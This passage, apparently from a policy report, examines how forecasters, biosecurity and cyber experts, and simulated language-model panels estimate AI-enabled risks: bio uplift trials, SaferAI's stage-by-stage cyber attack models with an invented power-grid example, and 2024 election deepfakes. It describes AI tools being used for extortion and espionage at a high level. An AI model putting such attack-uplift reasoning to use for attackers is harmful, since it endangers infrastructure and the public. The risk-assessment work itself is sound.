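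TIME applied the conditional forecast directly to the new test result, reporting that human-caused pandemics could now be five times more likely than a year before. The institute planned to ask the same people again to see whether they had raised their estimates as they said they would.

After the test result was public, Parry, Williams and colleagues put a similar question to a different panel of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. They asked for the probability of an accidental or deliberate outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was again 0.3%, although AI had by then met the condition under which the first panel's median specialist gave 1.5%.

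The two panels had different members, so this does not show that anyone abandoned a forecast. But the second panel evidently did not treat the test score as a fivefold increase in danger, and a regulator who had relied on the 1.5% would have had to explain why. The second panel's members also disagreed widely. A quarter gave 0.005% or less and a quarter gave 1% or more, a 200-fold gap.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

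The second panel's main task was to predict the result of an experiment. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with the kind of laboratory work that goes into building a virus. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to use only the internet, and the other half to use the internet plus the leading AI models of mid-2025 with safety filters switched off. The participants worked without human guidance for eight weeks, in 39 sessions of four hours.

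The main outcome was whether a person completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

Nine successes are too few to show much about AI's effect. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting a novice's chances by about three-quarters or multiplying them by about 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculated that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

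AI looked more helpful on less demanding measures. In one of the core tasks, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. A model that pooled the results estimated a 1.42-fold gain on a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This analysis was not part of the original plan, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

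The trial tested only novices working alone in a laboratory that the organisers had equipped, so it cannot refute the 1.5% forecast, which covers everyone who might cause an epidemic, including trained biologists and well-funded teams. A large gain would not have confirmed the forecast either, because causing an epidemic takes more than making a virus.

The size of the gain does not translate directly into risk, because gains at separate steps could compound. If AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.4 at each of five independent steps, the chance of completing all five would rise more than fivefold. The trial offers little support for such compounding, since the pooled estimate for the three core tasks together was only 1.32.

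The trial weakens one step in the argument that high test scores mean a higher risk of epidemics. The AI group could use o3, which had matched the virologists, and newer models as they came out, but about 95% of the group still failed to complete the core tasks. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices, unlike experts, often cannot recognise a wrong answer or ask the right follow-up question. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. A regulator that uses a virology test as a capability threshold therefore needs separate evidence that the attackers it has in mind could use the model's answers.

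As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published a similar laboratory trial with 2026 models. Researchers have found much larger gains for novices on biology tests done entirely on a computer. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their result as a worst case, because both the models and people's skill in using them are changing. Citing the 5.2% as evidence about a model released in 2026 would be a mistake.

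### Specialists against superforecasters

Before the results came out, nearly everyone expected the novices to do better than they did. The median forecaster in the survey by Parry and colleagues predicted that 12% would succeed without AI and 27% with it. Superforecasters came closest, with 8% and 16%. Virologists, who presumably knew the laboratory work best, were furthest off, with 30% and 40%. But the differences between the groups were not statistically significant, and a single trial is limited evidence of anyone's judgement.

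Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, this time knowing the trial's result. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 who had predicted the trial most accurately, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. The gap between these 15 and the full group is small compared with the 200-fold spread among all the forecasters.

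Parry and colleagues also asked what a future trial would have to find to change people's minds. If 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without, the median forecast of an outbreak would rise to 0.7%. If 50% succeeded with AI, it would rise to 1.3%. For a regulator, trial results like these are better conditions than a test score because they measure what people can do with a model, but they are much slower and more expensive to check. The forecasters expected only 7% of novices to succeed with AI if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

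The institute had studied the gap between specialists and superforecasters on a larger scale in its earlier Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In the tournament, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts estimated the chances of various threats to humanity, first alone and then in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. The experts generally gave higher probabilities of disaster than the superforecasters.

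Recruitment explains part of the difference. The organisers found some of the experts through organisations that work on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, and about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which this concern is common. Habits of reasoning may also matter, because a specialist can picture many detailed routes to a disaster, while a generalist is more likely to start from how rarely such disasters have happened. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a later exercise in which the institute brought together 22 people from the two camps to examine why they disagreed about AI.

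For some of the tournament's biological questions, the organisers asked for numbers without written reasons, because detailed reasons might have helped an attacker. This protects the public, but it leaves a regulator with little to examine or cite. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which relies on the tournament's biological forecasts, describes them as probably the best estimates in existence but says they may be wrong.

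Neither group has proved better calibrated than the other on catastrophes. Superforecasters earned their reputation on short-term questions. A yearly risk of 0.3% means an average of one epidemic about every 333 years, and 1.5% means one about every 67, so a few decades without one would be compatible with both estimates.

The forecasts that can be checked give mixed evidence. Both groups underestimated AI on the virology test, predicting its result years too late, and overestimated it in the laboratory trial, although superforecasters' predictions for the trial were more accurate. A regulator therefore can't correct for these errors by adjusting all the estimates in the same direction.

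### The 2026 panel on major AI risks

Superforecasters are sometimes more worried about AI than experts are. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the ninth survey of the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which covered AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public between 19 May and 10 June 2026. One question asked for the probability that, by the end of 2050, AI would drive an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%.

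Experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that such an event, if it happens, would come by 2035, and a 25% chance that it would come by 2031. Combined with the experts' 62% estimate, these figures imply a chance of roughly 31% by 2035 and 16% by 2031.

Fifty deaths is a low threshold compared with the disasters in the tournament, and one transport accident could reach it. This may be why the superforecasters did not show their usual caution. People who think AI is very unlikely to kill a tenth of humanity can still expect it to cause a serious accident within 25 years. The public's lower figure is harder to explain, though some people may have pictured something more dramatic than a software fault.

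The LEAP question's death threshold is almost the same as SB 53's, but its damage threshold is 100 times higher and, unlike the law, it doesn't limit how the harm must come about. Forecasters most often expected the event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and deliberate use of AI as a weapon. If an AI error in a power company's control system killed 60 people, the event would count under the LEAP question but would not fit the biological or cyberattack routes in SB 53. The 62% is therefore not an estimate of how often the law's definition would apply.

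The institute usually runs separate studies of particular risks so that it can recruit people who know each risk in detail, as it explained in a discussion of *Introducing LEAP*.

The survey also covered a much larger harm, in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The experts answered for two scenarios for AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

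| AI progress to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These are also conditional forecasts, but a regulator would find them harder to use than the virology question, because a tester can score a model on a set test but people could argue for years about whether progress had been "rapid". Forecasters also disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

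Other questions covered harms that can't be measured by deaths or a single incident. The median expert expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress was slow and $70 billion if it was rapid. The experts also gave a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040 if progress was rapid.

Experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two models from the AI company Anthropic. The Forecasting Research Institute did not count this as restricting a first release, because Anthropic had already released both models.

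## Cyber and infrastructure experts: estimating an attack step by step

The biosecurity specialists gave one probability for a long chain of events, so a regulator could not see which step worried them. Researchers at SaferAI, which works on AI risk management, ask about each step separately. Murray and colleagues described the method in December 2025, and a companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack.

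### From a scenario to an estimate

To choose which attacks to study, the researchers sorted attackers into five levels, from hobbyists to the most capable states, and combined these with types of target and methods of attack. They kept nine of the hundreds of possible combinations, favouring attacks that were realistic, common in the past and likely to benefit from AI. Experts had suggested stranger possibilities, such as an AI agent attacking self-driving cars with a worm. Murray and colleagues accept that their choice favours familiar attacks, but they expect new kinds to make up only a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. That seems reasonable for everyday losses, but less so for catastrophes, which may well be unfamiliar.

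They then split each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. They broke down the probability of success using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue that groups what attackers do into 14 tactics, such as gaining access or moving from one machine to another. An attack succeeds only if every stage in the model succeeds, but an attacker may have several options within a stage. For example, if a phishing email and a software flaw each give an independent 30% chance of getting in, an attacker who can try both has a chance of 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.3, or 51%.

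Splitting an attack into more stages makes each stage easier to estimate, but the model will leave out routes that an expert answering a broader question would have considered. Two experts may also imagine different techniques at the same stage, so their combined answers may describe an attack that nobody could carry out.

The researchers next estimated a baseline, which is the value of each factor when attackers get little or no help from AI. They drew on past incidents, police and industry statistics, and case studies, and one specialist reviewed each model. The data are poor because attackers rarely publicise failures and victims often keep quiet. To test whether reviewers were paying attention, the researchers gave one of them 12 probabilities, three of which they had falsified, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging, but they tested only one reviewer, and catching the planted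 errors does not show that the other nine figures were right.

To connect the factors to AI, the researchers used two existing tests. Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, which they ranked by how long the fastest human team took. BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities that companies had paid people to find. For each factor, the experts considered five tasks of increasing difficulty. They assumed each task in turn was the hardest an AI could reliably solve, then estimated the factor for attackers with full access to that AI.

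The tests sometimes match the factors only loosely. Neither test measures the ability to trick people, which is central to phishing, so the experts had to infer that ability from hacking skill.

The researchers collected the answers with the IDEA protocol, with superforecasters leading the discussion, and combined them by simulation. In each run, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from the ranges that expert gave, and multiplies the values together. The results of many runs form a distribution of possible yearly losses. Taking all the values in a run from one expert preserves the correlation between stages, since someone who is pessimistic about one stage is often pessimistic about the others.

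### An invented attack on a power grid

Suppose attackers make 20 serious attempts a year to black out a region. Half get into a power company's office network. One in ten of those crosses into the systems that control the grid, and one in 50 of those causes a blackout. Now suppose AI increases the number of attempts and helps attackers with the first two stages, but not the last.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Ratio | Share of the increase |
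|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 20 | 30 | 1.5 | 41% |
| Entering the office network | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 18% |
| Crossing into the control systems | 0.1 | 0.15 | 1.5 | 41% |
| Causing a blackout | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1 | 0% |
| Blackouts a year | 0.02 | 0.054 | 2.7 | 100% |

The expected rate rises from one blackout in 50 years to about one in 19. Because the ratios multiply, each share in the last column is the logarithm of one ratio divided by the logarithm of the overall ratio. For example, ln 1.5 / ln 2.7 is 41%. The increase in each of the nine cyber models is divided up in the same way.

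The extra attempts and the crossing into the control systems contribute equally. The chance of crossing rose by only five percentage points, compared with ten for entering the office network, but it started from a much lower figure, so its rise contributes more than twice as much as the rise for entering.

The last stage contributes nothing to the increase, but if a later model raised its probability from 2% to 4%, the rate would double to 0.108 blackouts a year. Raising the chance of entering the office network by the same two points, from 60% to 62%, would increase the rate by only about 3%. A tester with a limited budget should therefore first check whether models can help someone who already has access to the control systems.

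Errors in this stage can also change the yearly rate of blackouts without changing the ratio between the rates with and without AI. If the true figure were 0.2% instead of 2% in both cases, blackouts would be ten times rarer, but AI would still multiply them by 2.7. A regulator can therefore have more confidence in the ratio than in the yearly rate, although risk thresholds normally apply to the rate.

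### When the stages depend on each other

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if each one refers to attackers who have already passed the earlier stages. Murray and colleagues ask their experts for this, but an expert can easily think of an average attacker instead.

Suppose that two of the 20 attempts come from a skilled state group and 18 from ordinary criminals. The state group has a 95% chance of getting in, a 55% chance of then crossing into the control systems and a 20% chance of then causing a blackout. For the criminals, the figures are 45%, 5% and zero. The averages over all 20 attempts are 50%, 10% and 2%, the same as before. But the state group would cause 2 × 0.95 × 0.55 × 0.2, or about 0.21 blackouts a year, about ten times the original estimate. Most attackers who reach the last stage are from the state group, so the correct figure for that stage is about 14%, not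 2%.

Dependence can also make the estimate too high. AI might bring in ten extra attempts a year from beginners who have no chance of causing a blackout. Only the original 20 attempts could succeed, so the rate with AI would be 20 × 0.6 × 0.15 × 0.02, or 0.036. That is 1.8 times the baseline instead of 2.7. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their models do not link the number of attackers to the probability of success. National security specialists could help, since they know which groups are making the attempts.

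### What infrastructure specialists add

A hacker can estimate how hard it is to reach a control system, but people who run power grids can better judge what would happen next, including whether operators could isolate the affected equipment or switch to manual control in time to prevent a blackout. They would probably have the most to say about the 2% figure.

They also know how long repairs take. Suppose the blackout in our example costs the region $60 million a day. If engineers can restart the system in three days, the loss is $180 million. If the attackers have destroyed equipment that has no spares, the loss reaches $1 billion on the 17th day.

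The daily cost will probably rise once backup power runs out at hospitals, water pumps and phone masts. If it rises to $150 million a day from the fourth day, the total passes $1 billion on the ninth day instead of the 17th. Estimating the increase requires people from several sectors, since a grid engineer may not know how much fuel the local hospital keeps.

These answers determine how many blackouts would meet a harm threshold. If one in ten lasts at least nine days, there would be 0.002 such blackouts a year without AI and 0.0054 with it. If AI also helps attackers damage equipment, so that three in ten last that long, the rate rises to 0.0162 a year. That is about eight times the rate without AI, although blackouts of any length are only 2.7 times as common. An estimate of only the chance of a successful attack would miss most of this increase.

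SB 53's $1 billion threshold counts property damage, but much of the cost of a blackout is lost business, which may not count. A regulator given only a specialist's estimate of the total cost could not tell whether the blackout met the definition.

The nine cyber models express all harm in dollars, so they cannot show how often an attack would cause more than 50 deaths, although the researchers recognise that attacks on infrastructure can kill people. The models also focus on average losses. The researchers think damage per attack probably has a fat tail, meaning that a few enormous losses make up much of the total, and they recommend estimating that tail separately. They add that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds a certain amount, which is the estimate needed to apply a harm threshold.

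### What the nine models suggested

The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. These experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other eight scenarios, language models simulating experts produced the estimates, and one human specialist checked them for implausible values. The table shows whether expected yearly losses would rise or fall if attackers had the best AI of about October 2025.

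| Attacker's level (1–5) | Attack | Expected losses with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Phishing and email fraud | Up, by the largest ratio |
| 2 | Data theft using bought passwords | Up |
| 2 | Stealing passwords to sell to other criminals | Up |
| 3 | Overloading a company's systems | Up |
| 3 | Ransomware, small company (human panel) | Up |
| 3 | Ransomware, large company | Down |
| 4 | Sabotage of a small infrastructure facility | Up |
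| 4 | Sabotage of a large infrastructure facility | Up |
| 5 | Espionage by a leading state | Down |

At least part of the two apparent falls is an artefact of how the language models represent uncertainty. Their ranges were narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, which cut off the high values and lowered the average. The explanation in the language models' output was that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down.

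The researchers also estimated losses for an AI able to solve every task in the two tests, and these expected losses were higher than with the AI of 2025. According to the language models' explanations, the AI of 2025 could not give much help with sophisticated break-ins at large infrastructure facilities, but an AI able to solve all the tasks probably could. No single factor explained the increases across the nine scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the most important one.

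The human panel had trouble with some of the questions. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of the baseline, apparently made without taking the baseline into account. Another gave the same answer for all five levels of AI ability. Some experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's, as they would if they recognised that they might be wrong, but for others the width of the range had almost no connection to the distance from the group.

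The human panel also worked on the wrong scenario for a legislature concerned with catastrophes. In the baseline, a small company that pays a ransom pays about $550,000, and no such attack would come near $1 billion. The two sabotage scenarios might come close, but the estimates of AI's effect in those scenarios come from language models playing cybersecurity experts. SB 53's cyber provision also covers attacks that an AI carries out without human oversight, while these scenarios involve people using AI as a tool.

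The models assume that attackers can get around any safeguards on the AI and that defenders do not improve, which pushes the estimates up. They also leave out unfamiliar attacks and the largest losses, which pushes the estimates down. The researchers currently advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, but think the results can help people compare scenarios and set priorities.

### Language models as stand-in experts

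A human panel can need up to a month of part-time work for a single scenario, while a language model simulating experts can answer thousands of questions quickly and cheaply. It is harder to establish whether its answers are any good. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) is the most thorough attempt among these studies, but it is not a fully independent check because Fritz also contributed to the paper on the nine cyber models.

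They had a language model play five roles, such as a malware analyst and a former intelligence officer. This panel followed the Delphi method, with another instance of the model as the organiser.

For the first check, Lorenz and Fritz used questions with known answers. They hid one AI system's score on a hacking test, showed the panel the scores of other systems, and asked it to estimate the missing one. Estimates from the two leading models they used, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, were off by about 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, while guessing the mean of the other systems' scores gave errors of 12 to 20 points. But the simulated experts' ranges contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the test.

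Lorenz and Fritz's second check tested whether the panel used the evidence. When they hid the names of the AI systems and tests, the panel's estimates correlated weakly with the true scores on one test and negatively on the other two. With the names restored, the correlation was strongly positive on all three. The panel evidently drew on information the underlying model already had about the systems. An expert should do the same, but this means the method may work less well for an unreleased system that the model has no information about.

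These checks show that language models can predict test scores. The correct probability that an attacker with AI help will get into a power company isn't known, so Lorenz and Fritz compared the simulated panels' estimates for questions like this with those of human panels.

In an earlier study, two human panels estimated how likely criminals were to develop a piece of malware with AI help. Their estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points. Estimates from a panel simulated with GPT-5.1 differed from the first human panel's by an average of only 5 points, and so were far from the second's. Nobody knows which human panel was right. If it was the second, the simulated panel's agreement with the first shows only that its estimates were wrong in the same way.

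Two panels that agree may both be wrong, especially if they rely on the same sources. Language models learn from reports and articles that human specialists read and, in many cases, wrote. A simulated panel that matched the virologists would have overestimated the novices in the laboratory trial by just as much. Lorenz and Fritz treat agreement with humans as supporting evidence and say none of their checks can be final proof.

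Estimates that are similar on each question can also produce very different totals. In the ransomware scenario, the language models that SaferAI used gave probabilities within 6% of the human figures on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. If three quantities are each 70% too low, multiplying them gives 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or less than 3% of the correct value. In practice, the human panel's estimates of the increase in total risk were in some cases more than ten times as high as the models' estimates.

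Five simulated experts also don't provide five independent opinions. In the ransomware study, Lorenz and Fritz found that after discussion, different roles played by the same model differed by only 0.5 percentage points, compared with 4.4 points for the same role played by different models. A regulator that wanted a second opinion would learn more by asking another model than by giving the same model another role, and much more by asking a human expert such as a power engineer.

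The method's best feature may be that it is easy to repeat. The simulated panels gave oddly low estimates for ransom payments. Their written reasoning showed that most of the simulated experts had multiplied the $550,000 payment by the 30% chance that a victim pays, although the question was about victims who do pay. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question and ran it again, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median. An organiser could use a simulated panel this way to find ambiguous questions before taking up real experts' time.

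### Cyber thresholds stated as probabilities

Companies already have cyber thresholds, but they mostly state them in words rather than numbers. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, compared the safety frameworks of major developers. Google's referred to "sufficient uplift", Amazon's to "material uplift" and Microsoft's to "meaningful uplift". Two people could look at the same test results and disagree about whether a model had reached any of these thresholds. Jackson and colleagues want thresholds to be quantitative, even when the numbers are uncertain, so that people can tell when a model is getting close to one.

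They propose building such thresholds on Bayesian networks, diagrams in which each box holds a probability that depends on the boxes leading into it. SaferAI's models have the same form. When new evidence arrives, the analyst updates the probability in the relevant box and recalculates the rest. In the grid example, a test might show that a new AI model raises the chance of crossing into the control systems from 15% to 30%. The rate would rise from 0.054 to 0.108 blackouts a year, and the analyst wouldn't have to reconsider the other stages unless the new model affected them too.

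Murray and colleagues want to be able to say, for example, that if a model scores above a certain level on a test, we can be 90% confident that expected yearly damage will exceed $1 billion. A regulator could compare that estimate directly with a limit. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, suggest requiring developers to model the risks of their systems. Independent experts would audit these risk models, and the regulator would compare the results with a tolerance level set in advance.

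The main objection is false precision. A figure such as 0.054 is a product of guesses, though it looks like a measurement. If a regulator's limit were 0.05 blackouts a year, the grid estimate would be above it. But if the experts had put the chance of crossing into the control systems at 13% instead of 15%, the estimate would have been 0.047, below the limit. No panel can reliably tell 13% from 15%, so the regulator's decision would depend on noise in the experts' guesses.

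Supporters of numerical estimates reply that describing risk in words only hides the guesswork. With numbers, critics can find the stage they disagree with. Numerical predictions can also be checked against what happens. If a model predicts ten times as much damage and yearly losses do not change, the researchers have to look for the mistake. Murray and colleagues predict, for example, that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, attacks that both encrypt and steal a company's data should rise enough for security firms to notice.

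Correcting these predictions is harder than it sounds. Murray and colleagues admit that AI abilities and attack patterns are changing at the same time, which makes it hard to tell whether one caused the other. For rare events such as a long blackout, there would be almost no data to compare with the prediction.

The objection does rule out relying on whether a single estimate falls below the limit. A regulator could instead estimate the probability that the true rate is above the limit, and act if that probability exceeds, say, 20%. Small changes to one answer would then usually matter less, and a low best guess would not be enough to reassure the regulator if the experts were very unsure. The choice of 20% would be a value judgement, and the approach would work only if the experts gave ranges wide enough to reflect their uncertainty.

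Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines all combine probability estimates with fixed requirements for events considered unacceptable. For a power grid, a fixed requirement might be that operators can always disconnect the control systems from the office network, whatever the estimated chance of an attack. Such requirements are harder to set for an AI model itself, because developers do not understand its inner workings well enough to guarantee that it will never take a particular action. Touzet and colleagues call for research into systems that would allow such guarantees.

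### How quickly the estimates go out of date

GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the Cybench tasks in May 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% by autumn 2025. SaferAI's method can account for this improvement because the experts estimated the risk at several levels of ability, so an analyst can look up the estimate for the level a new model has reached. But once models can solve nearly every task, the test can no longer distinguish between them, and the experts have to redo their estimates with a harder one.

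Attackers' use of AI has changed just as fast. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases that the AI company Anthropic reported in 2025. Early in the year, a criminal with limited technical skill used an AI coding agent to extort data from 17 organisations within a month. By November, Anthropic had found a Chinese state-sponsored group using AI to do 80% to 90% of the tactical work in an espionage campaign. An expert who saw AI as an assistant after the first case would have needed to revise their estimates for several stages of an attack at once after the second.

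The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model attempts a multi-step attack. In its 2026 results, newer models got considerably further through these attacks than models released months earlier. Ranges are useful for step-by-step estimates because they test the stages in sequence, so a tester can see whether success at one stage makes the next easier. They cannot show how many people will attempt an attack or how long a real grid would take to recover.

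If a panel takes several months to finish, its estimates may therefore describe models that attackers no longer use. The chance that an attacker crosses into a control system may change with each model release, but the time it takes to replace a damaged transformer has little to do with the latest AI model. A regulator could keep the grid engineers' answers for years and ask the cyber specialists to review theirs whenever a new model does markedly better on a cyber range.

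## Election security experts: the forecasts for 2024 and what regulators did with them

Researchers can check election forecasts sooner than the grid estimates, because an election happens on a known date, while a long blackout may not happen for decades. Before the 2024 elections, security agencies and researchers in the US and the UK warned about how people might use AI to interfere. Within months, researchers had counted the cases they could find.

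### What the experts expected

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps state and local officials protect voting systems. In a note of 18 January 2024, CISA (2024) predicted that generative AI, which produces text, images, sound and video, would probably not create new risks for that year's elections but might amplify existing ones by making familiar attacks faster, cheaper and more sophisticated. CISA grouped its scenarios by target.

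| Target | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Voting process | False information about when, where or how to vote; forged election records |
| Election offices | Cloned staff voices that trick colleagues into giving access; better phishing emails; malware that evades detection; fake calls that jam phone lines |
| Election officials | Compromising fake videos; fake recordings of officials that cast doubt on the vote; publication of their private details |
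| Suppliers of voting technology | Phishing; a fake video in which a supplier seems to admit a security problem |

CISA mostly recommended ordinary defences, such as a second login step, confirming sensitive requests through another channel, and a staff passphrase that changes regularly. An election office could follow this advice without knowing how likely each attack was.

In May the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, concluded that generative AI would probably give domestic and foreign attackers better opportunities to interfere in elections, as Margolin and Pezenik reported in *DHS warns of threats to election posed by artificial intelligence* (2024). At an event run by the news outlet Semafor, CISA adviser Cait Conley repeated the January forecast and added that people no longer needed to know how to code to use malware.

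In the UK, much of the research came from the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. *Time running out to counter AI threats before election* (Horton, 2024) reports that in late May CETaS researchers urged the communications regulator Ofcom and the Electoral Commission to act before the July general election. The researchers also cautioned against fears that AI would directly decide results. King's College London's *AI-enabled influence operations* reports that they found examples of AI interference in only 19 of 112 national elections held since January 2023 or due in 2024. This share was bound to look low because some of the 112 elections had not happened yet.

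Most of these warnings described what attackers could do, without estimating how often they would do it. Some gave a confidence level. *2024 Election Threat Landscape* (2024), from E-ISAC, the electricity industry's centre for sharing threat information, expressed "high confidence" that malicious hackers would focus on election offices around the vote. In intelligence work, though, confidence usually describes the quality of the evidence rather than how many attacks to expect.

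Nobody can measure how well calibrated these experts were, because no agency asked them for the probability of a specific event. An agency could have asked, for example, how likely it was that cloned voices giving false voting instructions would reach at least 5,000 voters in one state by election day.

### What researchers counted

In the first American case, within days of CISA's note, New Hampshire voters received calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. In Taiwan, deepfakes (realistic AI forgeries) spread hoaxes about the outgoing president before the January election. Carr and Köhler (2024) describe both cases in *AI-pocalypse Now?*, report that people quickly exposed the deceptions, and conclude that AI disinformation campaigns had been less common and less effective than widely expected.

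CETaS monitored public reports of AI use during the summer 2024 European elections. It confirmed 16 viral cases in the UK general election and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined, according to IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections*.

Such counts depend on what researchers include. The German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP) searched 482 news articles and found 14 cases in France alone. Its study covered a longer period, from January to mid-July, and included parody and voter profiling as well as manipulation.

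Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections* reports that CETaS found far more viral AI disinformation in the US presidential election than in earlier votes, though still a moderate amount. In *Lessons Learned*, Sam Stockwell (2025), the lead author of the CETaS research, lists fabricated celebrity endorsements and networks of AI bots that posed as American voters.

In January 2025 Stockwell told a parliamentary committee that CETaS had found no conclusive evidence that AI meaningfully affected any 2024 election result. He gave two main reasons in *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute*. First, most misleading content came from ordinary false statements by politicians and influencers, and AI produced only a small share. Second, the people who consumed deepfakes often agreed with the message already, so the deepfakes hardened existing divisions instead of winning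 over undecided voters.

A count of viral cases would miss some effects that matter. Suppose 100,000 people in a district intend to vote, and a fake call persuades 2% of one candidate's 20,000 supporters who receive it to stay at home. The candidate loses 400 votes, and therefore the election if they would otherwise have won by 300. Turnout can vary by much more than 0.4% for ordinary reasons, and a survey of 1,000 of those intending voters would include, on average, only four of the 400 who stayed at home. Researchers could easily find no evidence of an effect even though the call decided the result.

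### Why the small effects do not settle the matter

CISA never forecast that AI would change an election result, and CETaS warned people not to expect it. Both forecasts fit the 2024 evidence fairly well. The more dramatic prediction in public debate, that deepfakes would overwhelm elections, did not come true.

Good defences may also have limited the damage. In October 2024, American agencies said Russia was behind a fake video of someone destroying ballots in Pennsylvania. Local officials had already debunked it, according to CISA's *Election Threat Updates*. But this doesn't show how many people would have believed the video without a quick response. To tell whether the defence was strong or the attack was weak, researchers would need to compare similar places that responded differently.

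Other harms do not appear in election results. Stockwell reported that some voters could no longer tell whether the election material they saw was authentic. People also made deepfake pornography of female politicians in the UK, and he worried that this would discourage women from standing for office. EPFL's *Can AI influence election outcomes?* describes a study that found only a marginal effect on elections but more division and widespread mistrust.

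Warnings about AI can add to mistrust. One British candidate faced online abuse because people thought AI had edited his profile picture and concluded he did not exist. Alexander Babuta, the director of CETaS, said fear of interference could be as damaging to democracy as the malicious content itself. An agency that publishes a frightening scenario therefore has to weigh how much it helps people prepare against how much suspicion it causes.

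Some operations may also have gone unseen. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, notes that encrypted services such as WhatsApp are hard to monitor, and that the extent of foreign interference in the 2016 election became clear only years later. However, CREST, a British research centre on security threats, estimated that Americans' direct exposure to online influence operations was tiny. Its *Disinformation* concludes that any large effect must have been indirect, and that there is little direct evidence of one.

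The models of 2024 were also less capable than later ones. *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots* (Stockwell, November 2025) reported more sophisticated disinformation, attempts to lower turnout, and attacks in which people plant false material for chatbots to repeat. The 2024 results are therefore weak evidence about elections in which people can use later models.

All these explanations are plausible, but a panel could combine them to excuse almost any failed warning. It can avoid this by recording in advance what would lower its estimate. For example, it might agree to lower the estimate if an election with better models and weaker defences also passed quietly. The 2026 midterms came close to those conditions.

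### Two commissions and their written decisions

Two American regulators had to decide in 2024 whether existing law covered some of these scenarios. One was the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone calls. In February it adopted *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), a ruling that covers AI voices in automated calls.

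The FCC based its ruling on the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. With some exceptions, the Act requires callers to get consent before using "an artificial or prerecorded voice", but it does not define "artificial". The FCC reasoned that an AI-generated voice is artificial, and so covered by the Act, because no person is speaking the words. The ruling took effect on 8 February, less than three weeks after news reports of the New Hampshire calls.

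The FCC could act quickly partly because it had opened an inquiry the previous November. Twenty-six state attorneys general supported its reading of the Act, no commenter opposed it, and a federal appeals court had described artificial voices in a similar way in 2023. The commission cited news reports about the fake Biden call and scammers who imitated people's relatives as evidence of harm.

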